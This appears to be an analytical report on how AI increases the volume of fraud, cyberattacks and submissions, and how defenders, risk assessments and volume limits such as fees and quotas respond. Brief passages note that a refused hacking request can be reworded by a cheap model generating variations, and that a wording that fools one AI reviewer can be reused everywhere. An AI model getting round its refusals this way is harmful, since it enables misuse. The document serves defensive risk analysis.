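A filter that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 9.5 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Over 1,000 attempts the chance is 63 per cent, and over 5,000 it is more than 99 per cent. To keep the risk the same when attempts increase tenfold, the defender has to cut the filter's failure rate to about a tenth.

When each successful attempt does limited harm, the number of successful attempts matters more than the chance of at least one. A bank that faces ten times as many fraudulent payments with the same filter should expect ten times as many losses. The chance of at least one successful attempt is the better measure when a single one would be a disaster, such as the theft of a signing key that lets an attacker pose as a trusted software supplier.

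Once a software flaw has been repaired on a computer, attacks that rely on that flaw fail there, no matter how many are sent. But the repair protects only machines whose owners have installed it, and it does not stop attacks that use other flaws. Volume therefore still helps an attacker who sends the old attack to many owners to find one who has not updated, or who uses cheap computing to look for new flaws.

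Many defences fall between these cases. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of attempts to get forbidden hacking help. If each attempt were independent, ten tries would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice a model tends to respond to the same request in a similar way each time, so repeating it is less likely to work than this calculation implies. Rewording it may work better, because a cheap language model can produce many variations and adjust them in response to refusals.

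Failed attempts can help the defender too, if they reveal who is attacking. Suppose the filter fails once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt it stops gives the defender a 1 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and shutting them out permanently. The attacker then has only about a 9 per cent chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts they are willing to make, because they will probably lose access first. This holds only if the attacker cannot return. Reporters banned from curl could come back under a new name, and an attacker who can do the same can keep trying, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success each time.

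### How attack and defence scale

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, so it is unclear who gains when both become more capable. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws change when both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment helps the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high.

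A simplified example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw to succeed. The second column gives the attacker's chance of success if the defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the third gives the chance if the defender has time to repair only 80 per cent of the flaws it finds.

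| Share of flaws each side finds | All finds repaired | 80% of finds repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 90% |

The dangerous period is when attacker and defender both search for flaws moderately well. When both search very little, the attacker probably finds nothing. When both search almost perfectly, the attacker finds nearly every flaw, but the defender does too, so few are left to exploit.

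In the third column, better searching never helps the defender much. An attacker who finds 99 per cent of the flaws succeeds nine times in ten, because the defender knew about most of the remaining flaws but had not fixed them. The example exaggerates the danger by treating all flaws as equally useful to an attacker, whereas a sensible team repairs the worst first. It still suggests that AI tools for finding flaws will favour defenders only if people or machines can also assess and repair what the tools find.

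The example also assumes that the two sides search independently. At curl they often don't, since several people run similar tools and report the same flaw. This overlap helps a defender who acts first, because each repair removes a flaw that an attacker with the same model would have found. But attackers may also find a flaw at about the same time as the maintainers, so the speed of repair matters more. Attackers can also use AI to look for similar mistakes near a published repair, as Stenberg reports many researchers do whenever curl announces one.

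### AI-assisted repair

Anthropic runs a free service called OSS-Scanner that searches important open-source software for vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes the results for his own project, curl. On 5 November the service sent the curl team a single batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with a suggested repair.

The team agreed that 5 of the 45 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. In the remaining case, the existing code was correct, and the suggested change would have introduced the weakness described in the report. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but only 5, or 11 per cent, described the kind of problem the service had claimed to find.

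Some suggested repairs were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and then write the repair. Eleven of the bugs were still pending 13 days after the batch arrived.

Most of the time the team spends on a report goes to assessing it. According to Stenberg's October slides, the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. The AI systems were weakest at assessment, because they tended to call harmless bugs vulnerabilities. Better judgement about which reports matter would therefore help the team more than better automatic repairs. AI has already taken over one laborious part of the assessment, since most reports now come with a small program that reproduces the problem.

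These results come from one unusually well-examined project. A less examined program probably contains more serious flaws, and its owners might find a similar scan much more useful. Stenberg was considering whether to stay in the scheme because so many of the findings were trivial. One would also expect trivial findings near the bottom of the table, where defenders have already removed most of the serious flaws. In his slides, he notes that new findings tend to be less serious and predicts that the wave will probably slow eventually.

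### When AI does the reviewing

AI could increase review capacity by checking submissions. This works best where a machine can test the answer. For example, a computer can run a program that is supposed to crash curl and see whether it does, and it can repeat this for thousands of programs without anybody reading a report. *Flow-by-Flow* leaves fields with such tests out of its argument for that reason. No such test exists for whether an invention is new enough for a patent or whether a court should believe a witness.

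Automated checking can also create work for people. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* gives the example of a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions and now has a machine check all of them. Suppose the firm handles 100,000 transactions and the checks flag 2 per cent for human review. Staff used to receive 200 flagged cases, and now they receive 2,000. The firm may catch far more fraud, but only if it has people to deal with the extra 1,800 cases. A more precise checker could reduce that number. The effect on staff depends on how often the machine flags a transaction and how long each case takes to settle.

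Adding more AI checkers helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* cites an experiment by Kohli (2026) with nine leading language models from seven families. The models did tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another. Together they supplied about as much information as two independent judges.

The difference is large when an institution relies on several checks in a row. If each checker misses one error in ten, nine independent checkers would all miss about one error in a billion, while two would both miss one in 100. Kohli's ratio applies to those models and tasks, and other combinations may do better, especially if the checkers use different methods or evidence. But if they all read the same summary, none can notice a warning that the summary left out.

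Attackers can also exploit shared errors. A person who finds wording that an AI reviewer wrongly accepts can send it to every institution that uses that reviewer. Human reviewers make more varied mistakes, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. Correcting the AI reviewer protects every institution that uses it, but someone has to discover the trick first.

### Who answers for the decision

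Naito has a more basic objection to letting AI check AI. If the person responsible for a decision approves it by relying on a machine's unverified work, they certify something that nobody has reviewed. They must therefore verify the machine's work, which takes the time they lacked in the first place.

An office does not need a person to check every item, because it can measure how often its AI reviewer goes wrong by having people examine a random sample. If they check 300 approvals thoroughly and find no mistakes, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of approvals are wrong. The sample does not need to grow with the number of approvals, so sampling can keep up with rising volume when item-by-item review cannot.

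Sampling is much less useful against rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one approval in 100,000 is wrong, people would have to check about 300,000 approvals. The result also holds only while the submissions stay similar, and people who want to deceive the reviewer will change theirs once they learn what it accepts. Sampling therefore suits high-volume decisions with moderate, reversible mistakes better than it suits approving a drug or a weapon.

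A person who checks everything the AI approves may miss a higher share of errors as the AI becomes more accurate, because people are bad at spotting things that rarely happen. Bastani and Cachon (2025), cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculated that an employer would have to pay supervisors more to stay alert as the AI improved.

People formally responsible for checking work have not always checked it properly. In a 2025 case in the US state of Georgia, a lawyer's filing cited court decisions that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, and only the appeal court noticed. By one estimate, AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews in full at a leading AI conference in 2026, although the organisers had assigned the papers to human experts. A reviewer who is short of time can give the work to AI without telling anyone, and the institution's records will still show a human decision.

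The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system they could not really control. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* says that much of the real control lies in the confidence threshold, the setting that determines which cases software decides alone and which it passes to a person. Suppose the licensing office sets its threshold so that an official sees 200 of the 3,000 applications each month. The official may be responsible for all 3,000, but whoever chose the threshold has decided that nobody will read the other 2,800.

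## How a risk assessment can estimate future volume

An office can hire reviewers before its workload triples only if someone has forecast the increase. The main safety tests that AI developers run before a release do not provide this forecast, because they measure what a model can do, not how often people will use it for harm.

### Capability thresholds

Developers usually decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, test each new model for them, and add safeguards if the model reaches a set threshold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's process in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Staff identify plausible ways someone could cause severe harm, then test the model on tasks that stand in for the capabilities involved. They treat a low score as evidence that the model needs no special safeguards. If the score is high, they restrict what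 users can get from the model, and a red team tries to get around the restrictions. The red team's attempts give some idea of how hard the capability is to reach, but Shah and colleagues concede that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Its threshold for new weapons is tied to a practical limit, the small number of world-leading specialists, which the policy suggests is only in the hundreds. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of such a specialist. Both thresholds concern what a person or team could do with the model, not how many would try.

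The policy indirectly raises the question of how many people will attempt harm. It recommends that developers whose models pass the first threshold argue convincingly that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". That likelihood depends partly on how many people try. Anthropic (2026) also introduced Risk Reports in February, which it says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". An estimate of the number of actors and attempts would fit in such a report.

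The method matters beyond the companies that use it because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Thresholds are useful when a model falls well short of them, because if it cannot help with an attack at all, nobody needs to estimate how many people would ask it to. They are less useful once a model has crossed them, because the result does not show how much harm to expect or how much a safeguard would prevent. They can also miss a model that gives nobody a new ability but makes a familiar act much easier. Most adults could write a letter of objection before AI, so testing whether a model could write one would not have predicted the surge in letters to councils.

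Some developers also measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance when they have AI. Vaccaro and colleagues report that OpenAI, for example, has promised to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create biological threats. The researchers propose dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, so a ratio of 5 means that people perform five times as well with AI.

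An uplift trial usually fixes the number of attempts, because the researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to try. Suppose one model doubles an attack's success rate without changing the number of attempts, and another leads to ten times as many attempts at the original success rate. A trial that measured success rates would give the first model a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1, although the second would cause five times as many successful attacks as the first. Vaccaro and colleagues also allow measures of speed, such as items completed per minute, which would detect part of the increase in attempts. But no such trial can count the people who would take up an activity because it had become easier.

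### Estimating actors and attempts

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate these numbers directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected harm from a type of cyberattack as:

annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

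The first two terms give the volume of attacks. Their combined increase is the volume uplift:

volume uplift = (actors with AI × attempts per actor with AI) ÷ (actors without AI × attempts per actor without AI)

One scenario concerns gangs of about ten people who use ransomware against firms with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Without AI, the most likely values are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That makes 2,000 attempts, 128 successes and roughly $102 million of harm a year.

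Most of these figures are informed guesses. Murray and colleagues arrived at 10 gangs by starting from an estimated 700 ransomware groups and individuals and assuming that 200 were gangs of the right size. They then narrowed these to those that attack firms of this size (40 per cent), both steal and encrypt data (40 per cent), and break in through software flaws (29 per cent). Their plausible range is 1 to 40 gangs.

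The figure of 200 attempts combines three estimates. If an attempt takes an average of five person-days and six members carry out attacks, the gang could make six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues halved this because a small gang would struggle to coordinate so many, which gives about 150 a year. They also worked backwards from reported successes, which gave 350, and from the assumption that a gang needs one paying victim a month to keep going, which gave 400. They gave most weight to the first estimate.

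The attack's chance of success is the product of the probabilities of its nine steps, from getting into the network to encrypting the files, so small gains compound. If AI made each step 10 per cent more likely to succeed, the attack would be about 2.4 times as likely to succeed.

#### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues then asked how AI would change each number. They linked the answers to two hacking benchmarks, one of security puzzles and one of real software flaws. An expert had to estimate, for example, how many gangs would carry out the attack if an AI system could solve every puzzle up to a certain difficulty. The expert gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were in that range.

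The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made their estimates separately, discussed them at an online workshop and then revised them. Each had to supply about 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, so the researchers did not ask them about the other eight scenarios. For those they used simulated experts, five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as different kinds of specialist. The simulated experts also assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared with the humans' estimates.

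The table shows how total expected harm changed in the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI available in October 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Diverting invoice payments through phishing | Rose most |
| One to three criminals | Using bought passwords to steal data for extortion | Rose |
| One to three criminals | Stealing login details and selling them | Rose |
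| Gang of about ten | Overloading a company's online services | Rose |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against smaller firms | Rose |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against large firms | Fell |
| Leading state-level unit | Sabotaging a regional electricity company | Rose |
| Leading state-level unit | Sabotaging a large electricity company | Rose |
| Top unit of a leading state | Stealing secrets from a weapons maker | Fell |

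The two decreases are probably not real. The simulated experts thought unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

AI increased both the quantity and the quality of attacks. No single term in the formula accounted for most of the change across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. Volume increased most in invoice fraud and in data theft with bought passwords, both carried out by attackers with few resources.

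In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely values were 12 gangs and 215 attempts per gang with the AI of October 2025, and about 18 gangs and 250 attempts per gang with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. These values imply a volume uplift of about 1.3 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. But the plausible ranges for the more capable AI are 5 to 64 gangs and 72 to 712 attempts per gang.

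The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates were close, differing by 6 per cent on average and by no more than 15 per cent, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Such differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if estimates of actors, attempts and damage are each 70 per cent lower, their product is about 97 per cent lower.

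The human experts also disagreed most about quantities, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. The group was also small, with nine volunteers, and one of them gave a figure only a third of the starting value, as if AI would hinder the attackers. Even so, the comparison gives reason to doubt the finding that attempts per actor matter least, because that finding rests largely on simulated experts, who gave lower estimates than humans for this kind of number.

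### Speed or the risk of detection

The experts also disagreed about what determines how often a gang attacks. Some thought it was how fast the gang can work, because finding flaws and writing exploits take up much of its time. AI can do most of this work. Others doubted that a gang would want to attack much more often, because each attack might draw police attention.

Murray and colleagues' starting estimate mostly supports the first view, because it treats staff time as the limit. They found no shortage of vulnerable firms, and tools and servers cost little compared with ransoms. If AI cut the work from five person-days per attempt to one, the same calculation would give about 750 attempts a year instead of 150. The simulated experts' figure of 250 makes sense only if something other than staff time would limit the gang.

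The risk of detection could keep the number of attacks from rising, even if AI makes each one easier. Suppose the police have a 0.2 per cent chance of identifying a gang from each attack it attempts. At 200 attempts a year, the gang has a 33 per cent chance of being identified that year. At 1,000 attempts, the chance is 86 per cent, so a cautious gang might use AI to save work and attack no more often than before.

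But speed can also make each attack safer for the attacker. Murray and colleagues cite the security company Secureworks, which found that the average time ransomware gangs spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than a day in 2023. Secureworks thought the gangs were probably hurrying to avoid detection. If AI cut the risk per attempt to a fifth of its earlier level, the gang could make 1,000 attempts with the same 33 per cent risk as before. Forecasts from the two views therefore differ only to the extent that AI speeds up attacks without making them harder to detect.

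Experts also disagreed about the number of gangs. Some argued that technical skill is not the main barrier to entry, because established ransomware groups demand trust and sometimes money from newcomers. LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available ransomware, although victims may not take threats from an unknown group seriously. Detection limits how many attacks each gang can carry out, but it limits the total much less if new gangs keep forming.

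Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of their risk model because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assumed that attackers could use an AI model without safeguards. Both choices push the estimates up. If the number of attempts doubles while better defences halve the success rate, the number of successful attacks stays the same, though security staff still face twice as many attempts.

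The estimates are also out of date in the other direction. In October 2025 the best systems solved about 55 per cent of the security puzzles and 12.5 per cent of the tasks built on real flaws. Models that can take over a hardened company network without help are probably closer to the hypothetical AI that solves every task. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that other experts could see which assumptions those experts disagreed with.

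### A procedure for estimating volume

An agency or developer can make a rough estimate of future volume without collecting 50 answers from each of nine experts. The procedure below starts from the cost of the activity instead of a benchmark score.

1. Name the practical limit. Decide what counts as one attempt, count present attempts as well as possible, and identify the scarce input that keeps the number down.
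2. Estimate how much of the total cost AI removes, including time and effort. Use what the AI can do now and what it may do by the end of the period.
3. Turn the lower cost into a range of volumes. Use a range of elasticities if the activity already exists, or a break-even calculation, which is better at showing sudden growth, if the possible targets can be counted.
4. Find the next limit. Work out how many attempts the other inputs would allow, and cap the estimate there.
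5. Compare the result with review capacity. Include honest users, because they take up reviewers' time too.

The fourth step also requires an estimate of how long the next limit will last. If offenders can easily switch to a method that avoids the limit, it should cap only the short-term forecast.

The procedure cannot produce a ratio for a kind of attack that has never happened, because the denominator of the volume uplift is zero. Murray and colleagues point out that an estimate must then start from absolute numbers, such as how many groups would want to carry out the attack and how many could get what they need. These numbers are harder to defend than an increase on a known figure.

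#### An illustrative grant scheme

Suppose a government agency gives $10,000 grants to small businesses. The figures in this example are invented. Each year the agency receives 18,000 honest applications and 2,000 fraudulent ones. A proper review takes an hour and catches 80 per cent of frauds, and the reviewers have 25,000 hours a year in total.

The agency concludes that the work of inventing a convincing business and its paperwork limits fraud. AI will make some of that work unnecessary, but a fraudster still needs a bank account in the name of each business. The agency estimates criminals could open 20,000 such accounts a year.

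| | Now | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fraudster's cost that AI removes | | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Elasticity | | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fraudulent applications if accounts were unlimited | 2,000 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 63,000 |
| Fraudulent applications with 20,000 accounts | 2,000 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest applications | 18,000 | 19,000 | 22,000 | 30,000 |
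| Review time available for each, up to an hour | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 56 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Share of frauds caught | 80% | 80% | 74% | 40% |
| Fraudulent grants paid | 400 | 480 | 1,300 | 12,000 |
| Annual loss | $4 million | $4.8 million | $13 million | $120 million |

The number of fraudulent applications is 2,000 × (1 − share of cost removed)^(−elasticity). The elasticities cover roughly the range that economists have found for lawful buyers of AI and cloud computing, which may be a poor guide to fraud. As in the licensing office, the share of frauds caught falls in proportion with the review time available.

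In the high case, fraudulent applications rise tenfold but losses rise thirtyfold, because the reviewers are also overloaded. With enough staff to spend a full hour on each application, the agency would lose $40 million instead of $120 million. The extra 25,000 hours would cost $1.25 million at $50 an hour, so preparing for the high case could be worthwhile even if the agency thinks it is unlikely.

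The limit on bank accounts matters nearly as much. Without it, the agency in the high case would receive 63,000 fraudulent applications, have 16 minutes for each review and lose almost $500 million. An agency that learned of a new way to open business accounts online would have to revise its forecast even if AI had not improved.

The low and high cases are both somewhat extreme, because each combines two assumptions that push the result in the same direction. If AI removed 90 per cent of the cost but the elasticity were only 0.5, the agency would receive about 6,300 fraudulent applications. Murray and colleagues address this with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations from the experts' ranges. The simulation shows how often each result occurs, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the ranges. For a small agency, three or four cases with written reasons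 may be just as informative and are easier to challenge.

### Rare catastrophes

Some harms are so rare that the expected number in a year is far below one. If events are independent and occur at an average rate of λ a year, then:

chance of at least one in a year = 1 − e^(−λ)

Suppose AI raises the expected number of catastrophic attacks of a certain kind from 0.01 to 0.1 a year. The chance of at least one attack in a year rises from about 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Over ten years, the chance rises from 9.5 per cent to 63 per cent.

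Smaller changes in several factors can combine to produce a tenfold increase. The old rate of 0.01 successes a year could come from five groups that each make one attempt every ten years, with a 2 per cent chance of success. If AI doubles the number of groups, doubles how often each one tries, and raises the chance of success to 5 per cent, the expected number of successes rises to 0.1 a year. A trial that measured only the chance of success would show a 2.5-fold increase, which a trial designed to detect a fivefold effect could easily miss.

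Waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs would be a very slow way to detect the change. The chance of a year without one is 99 per cent at the old rate and 90.5 per cent at the new one, so a single quiet year does little to distinguish them. Ruling out the higher rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 quiet years, and the technology would have changed many times by then.

The formula also assumes that one attack does not make another more likely. If a success inspired imitators, or several groups obtained the same tool at once, attacks would come in clusters. For the same average number of attacks, a year with at least one would be less likely, but years with attacks would tend to have more of them.

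An average can hide years of extreme harm. Murray and colleagues note that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the expected harm, and that experts find these cases hard to judge. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount. That figure is often more useful for a hospital system or a power grid, because money saved in quieter years cannot repair a loss beyond a certain size.

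### Indicators that would correct the estimate

Successful attacks may be rare or hidden, so an assessor also needs to track the numbers used in the forecast. Failed and blocked attempts usually appear sooner than successes. For biological weapons, they might include refused orders for dangerous materials and repeated requests that an AI company has blocked. Better detection can also raise these counts, so the assessor has to record any change in how an organisation looks for such attempts.

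Prices can help test whether the forecast has the right limit. If the predicted limit is a shortage of bank accounts, the price of a ready-made account should rise as AI makes paperwork easier. If the price falls instead, criminals may have found a new supply, in which case the forecast's limit is too low. Money mules' fees could provide the same test for bank fraud.

The share of first-time offenders helps separate the two terms that make up volume. A rise in attempts by known gangs suggests that AI is saving them time, whereas a rise in newcomers suggests that it has lowered the barrier to entry. For ransomware, investigators could also record the hours of human work each attack seems to have taken. If those hours fell sharply but gangs attacked no more often, that would support the experts who think the risk of detection determines how often gangs attack.

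The grant agency cannot rely on the number of frauds it catches to measure growth in attempts. In the high case, attempts would rise tenfold, but the agency would catch only five times as many frauds as now, or 8,000 a year. It would learn more by thoroughly checking 300 randomly chosen grants after approval. If it approves every honest application, it should find about 7 frauds among them now, 17 in the middle case and 86 in the high case. It would also find about 7 in the low case, so it could not tell a small increase from none.

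The agency could repeat this check every three months and replace the assumed volumes with what it finds.

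## Limiting volume on purpose

An agency that expects more applications than it can review must find more reviewers or take in fewer applications. Governments can similarly regulate either how much fuel each machine burns or how much everyone burns in total.

An efficiency standard limits resource use per unit of activity. Suppose a government requires cars to use 20 per cent less petrol per kilometre. If drivers cover 10 per cent more kilometres because each kilometre is cheaper, petrol use falls by 12 per cent instead of 20. If driving then grows by 2 per cent a year for other reasons, petrol use returns to its old level in about six and a half years, even though every car still meets the standard.

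A cap limits the total amount of a harmful activity. The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, issues a limited number of permits, and power stations and factories need one for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. If better machinery leads factories to produce more, they bid up the price of permits, but emissions stay within the cap. The cap covers only the countries and industries in the scheme, so a company can escape it by moving production elsewhere.

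Most safeguards against the misuse of AI work like an efficiency standard, in that they reduce the harm per attempt but don't limit the number of attempts. If a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and offenders make ten times as many requests, ten times as many get through. A cap would limit the total, but nobody can cap fraud directly because offenders wouldn't comply with a permit system. A cap has to apply to something that both offenders and honest people use, such as a bank account, a submission form or an AI service, so it also burdens honest people.

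### Desirable inefficiency

In their 2018 article "Desirable Inefficiency," Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle used the term to mean deliberately making a system slower or costlier than it needs to be, to protect something that would be lost if the system were more efficient. One of their examples is IEX, an American stock exchange that sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable. The cable delays each order by 350 millionths of a second, enough to stop the fastest traders from profiting at other investors' expense.

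A small delay can limit volume. Apple designs the iPhone so that checking a passcode takes about 80 milliseconds. The owner never notices, but a thief trying all 2.2 billion combinations of six lowercase letters and digits would need five and a half years. The delay works because the thief needs far more attempts than the owner. Limits on volume are harder to design when honest people also make many attempts, or when an offender needs only a few.

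| Instrument | How it limits volume | Who pays | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Makes low-value attempts unprofitable | Everyone, in money | Paying it, or packing more into each item |
| Computational puzzle | Uses up computer time on each attempt | Everyone, in computing and delay | Using hijacked or faster computers |
| Quota | Restricts attempts per person | Heavy users | Submitting through other people |
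| Identity check | Restricts accounts per person | People without documents | Renting or stealing identities |
| Waiting time | Uses up a person's hours on each attempt | People with little time to spare | Hiring others to wait |
| AI provider's limit | Restricts or closes accounts | Customers, including some blocked by mistake | Opening new accounts or downloading a model |

### Fees and taxes

Patent offices have long charged for applications that take more work to examine. A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what it protects, and in 2008 the European Patent Office introduced a charge for excess claims. It now charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. According to research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, applicants responded to the 2008 charge by filing fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection. The charge may therefore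 have reduced examiners' work by less than it reduced the number of claims.

In the United States, patent applicants pay fees for extra claims but very little for longer descriptions, and descriptions have grown longer for more than two decades. Some patent advisers recommend merging several claims into one to avoid fees. A language model can now do this rewriting in seconds, so a fee on any single feature of an application is becoming easier to avoid.

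A fee stops only people who expect to gain less than they would pay. Heiding and colleagues estimated that an automated scam email cost 14 cents and brought in $1.72 on average. A charge of $1.58 per email would remove that profit, but it would also cost someone who sends 20 ordinary emails a day more than $11,000 a year. The same charge would hardly affect a ransomware gang that expected to make thousands of dollars from each attempt.

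Governments could also tax the use of AI. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage tax on token purchases. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. Final users would pay the tax, but businesses that use AI to supply other businesses would not. The tax is meant to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers, not to prevent misuse.

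A tax at that rate would only weakly limit volume. It would cut token use by roughly 10 per cent at Demirer and colleagues' preferred elasticity of about 1.1, and probably by less, because their estimate includes customers who merely switch sellers. If the price of a given level of capability keeps falling by 70 per cent a year, the decline would cancel out the tax in about a month. To keep the price constant, a government would have to raise the tax to 233 per cent after one year and to more than 1,000 per cent after two.

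The tax would affect fraudsters even less. It would add less than half a cent to each of Heiding and colleagues' automated emails, which cost about 4 cents each in AI use.

Irwin and colleagues accept that a company could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers. They suggest studying an international register of advanced chips, which would show who can do this. They also acknowledge that AI companies might pass the tax on to customers and price out those who can barely afford the service.

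Another option is to tax computing operations instead of tokens. Such a tax may be easier to audit, but a developer who halved the number of operations needed for each answer would also halve the tax on it. The tax on each answer would therefore shrink as AI became more efficient, which is when a limit on volume would matter most.

### Computational puzzles

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, a 1992 paper by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, proposes requiring computer time instead of money to send an email. The sender's computer must solve a puzzle specific to the message and its recipient. Solving it takes a moderate amount of work, but checking the answer takes almost none.

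Suppose a computer must spend ten seconds solving a puzzle before it sends each email. A person who sends 30 emails a day uses five minutes of computer time and barely notices. But a spammer's computer can send only 8,640 emails a day, so sending a million a day takes 116 computers.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that spammers can hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own. They calculated that the puzzles would have to be about as hard to make spam unprofitable as to contain spammers who used hijacked machines. But records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would also stop a significant number of legitimate senders from sending as much email as they did.

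In the example, a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers could send 86 million messages a day. Making each puzzle last ten minutes would cut that to 1.4 million, but a school with one computer would then need a week to email 1,000 parents. At 5 cents an hour, ten minutes of computing would also add less than a cent to each message, so a fraudster who earned $1.72 from each tailored email could afford to rent the computers. Puzzles therefore work better against mass messages that earn almost nothing each than against the tailored scams that AI makes cheap.

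### Quotas

A quota limits how many attempts each person may make, no matter how much they would pay. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, introduced one for all its users in October 2026. Each person may submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once.

Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be "an easily discernible, practical limit" on how fast anyone could write papers. Volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. AI removed that limit. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Boboris describes the quota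 as a stopgap while arXiv works out what a reasonable rate is and improves its moderation tools.

The quota followed several narrower measures. According to Gault (2026), arXiv had already stopped taking most review articles and opinion papers in computer science, required new authors to have an established author endorse them, and announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-generated work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors took up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

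Total submissions did not fall in the first month of the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October, 4 per cent more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate barely changed. The total might have been higher without the cap. The share from heavy users may also have fallen, which would help moderators even if the total stayed the same.

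A quota per person does not cap the total unless the number of people is fixed. If 42,000 people each submitted one paper in October, none reached the limit, and the same people could have submitted 84,000 without exceeding it. The rule also applies only to the person who uploads a paper, not its other authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by having different members upload the papers.

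STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set a stricter quota for 2027. Nobody's name may appear on more than five submissions, so coauthors cannot avoid the limit by taking turns uploading papers, although they can ask for an exception. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that the two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions and that 1,200 to 1,600 seemed likely this time, or many more without new rules. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had already risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

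The public list of STOC submissions still shows 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number. If each paper needed three readers, the 99 members of the programme committee would each have about 50 papers to read instead of 24, unless they found outside help. A limit of five papers per author may have stopped a few very prolific people, but everyone else could still submit more, and newcomers could join.

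STOC also requires authors to record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining each paper. The main purpose is to check that they understand their own result, but it also adds work to every submission. An author with five papers has to prepare five explanations or share the task with co-authors.

Another way to limit intake is to refuse a whole category of work. Cohen (2026), who directs the social science archive SocArXiv, reports that the archive turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. The pause gave moderators time to write a policy, and SocArXiv hoped authors would find other outlets. Such a closure reduces volume regardless of how many people want to submit, but it excludes good papers along with bad ones and shifts some of the moderation to other outlets.

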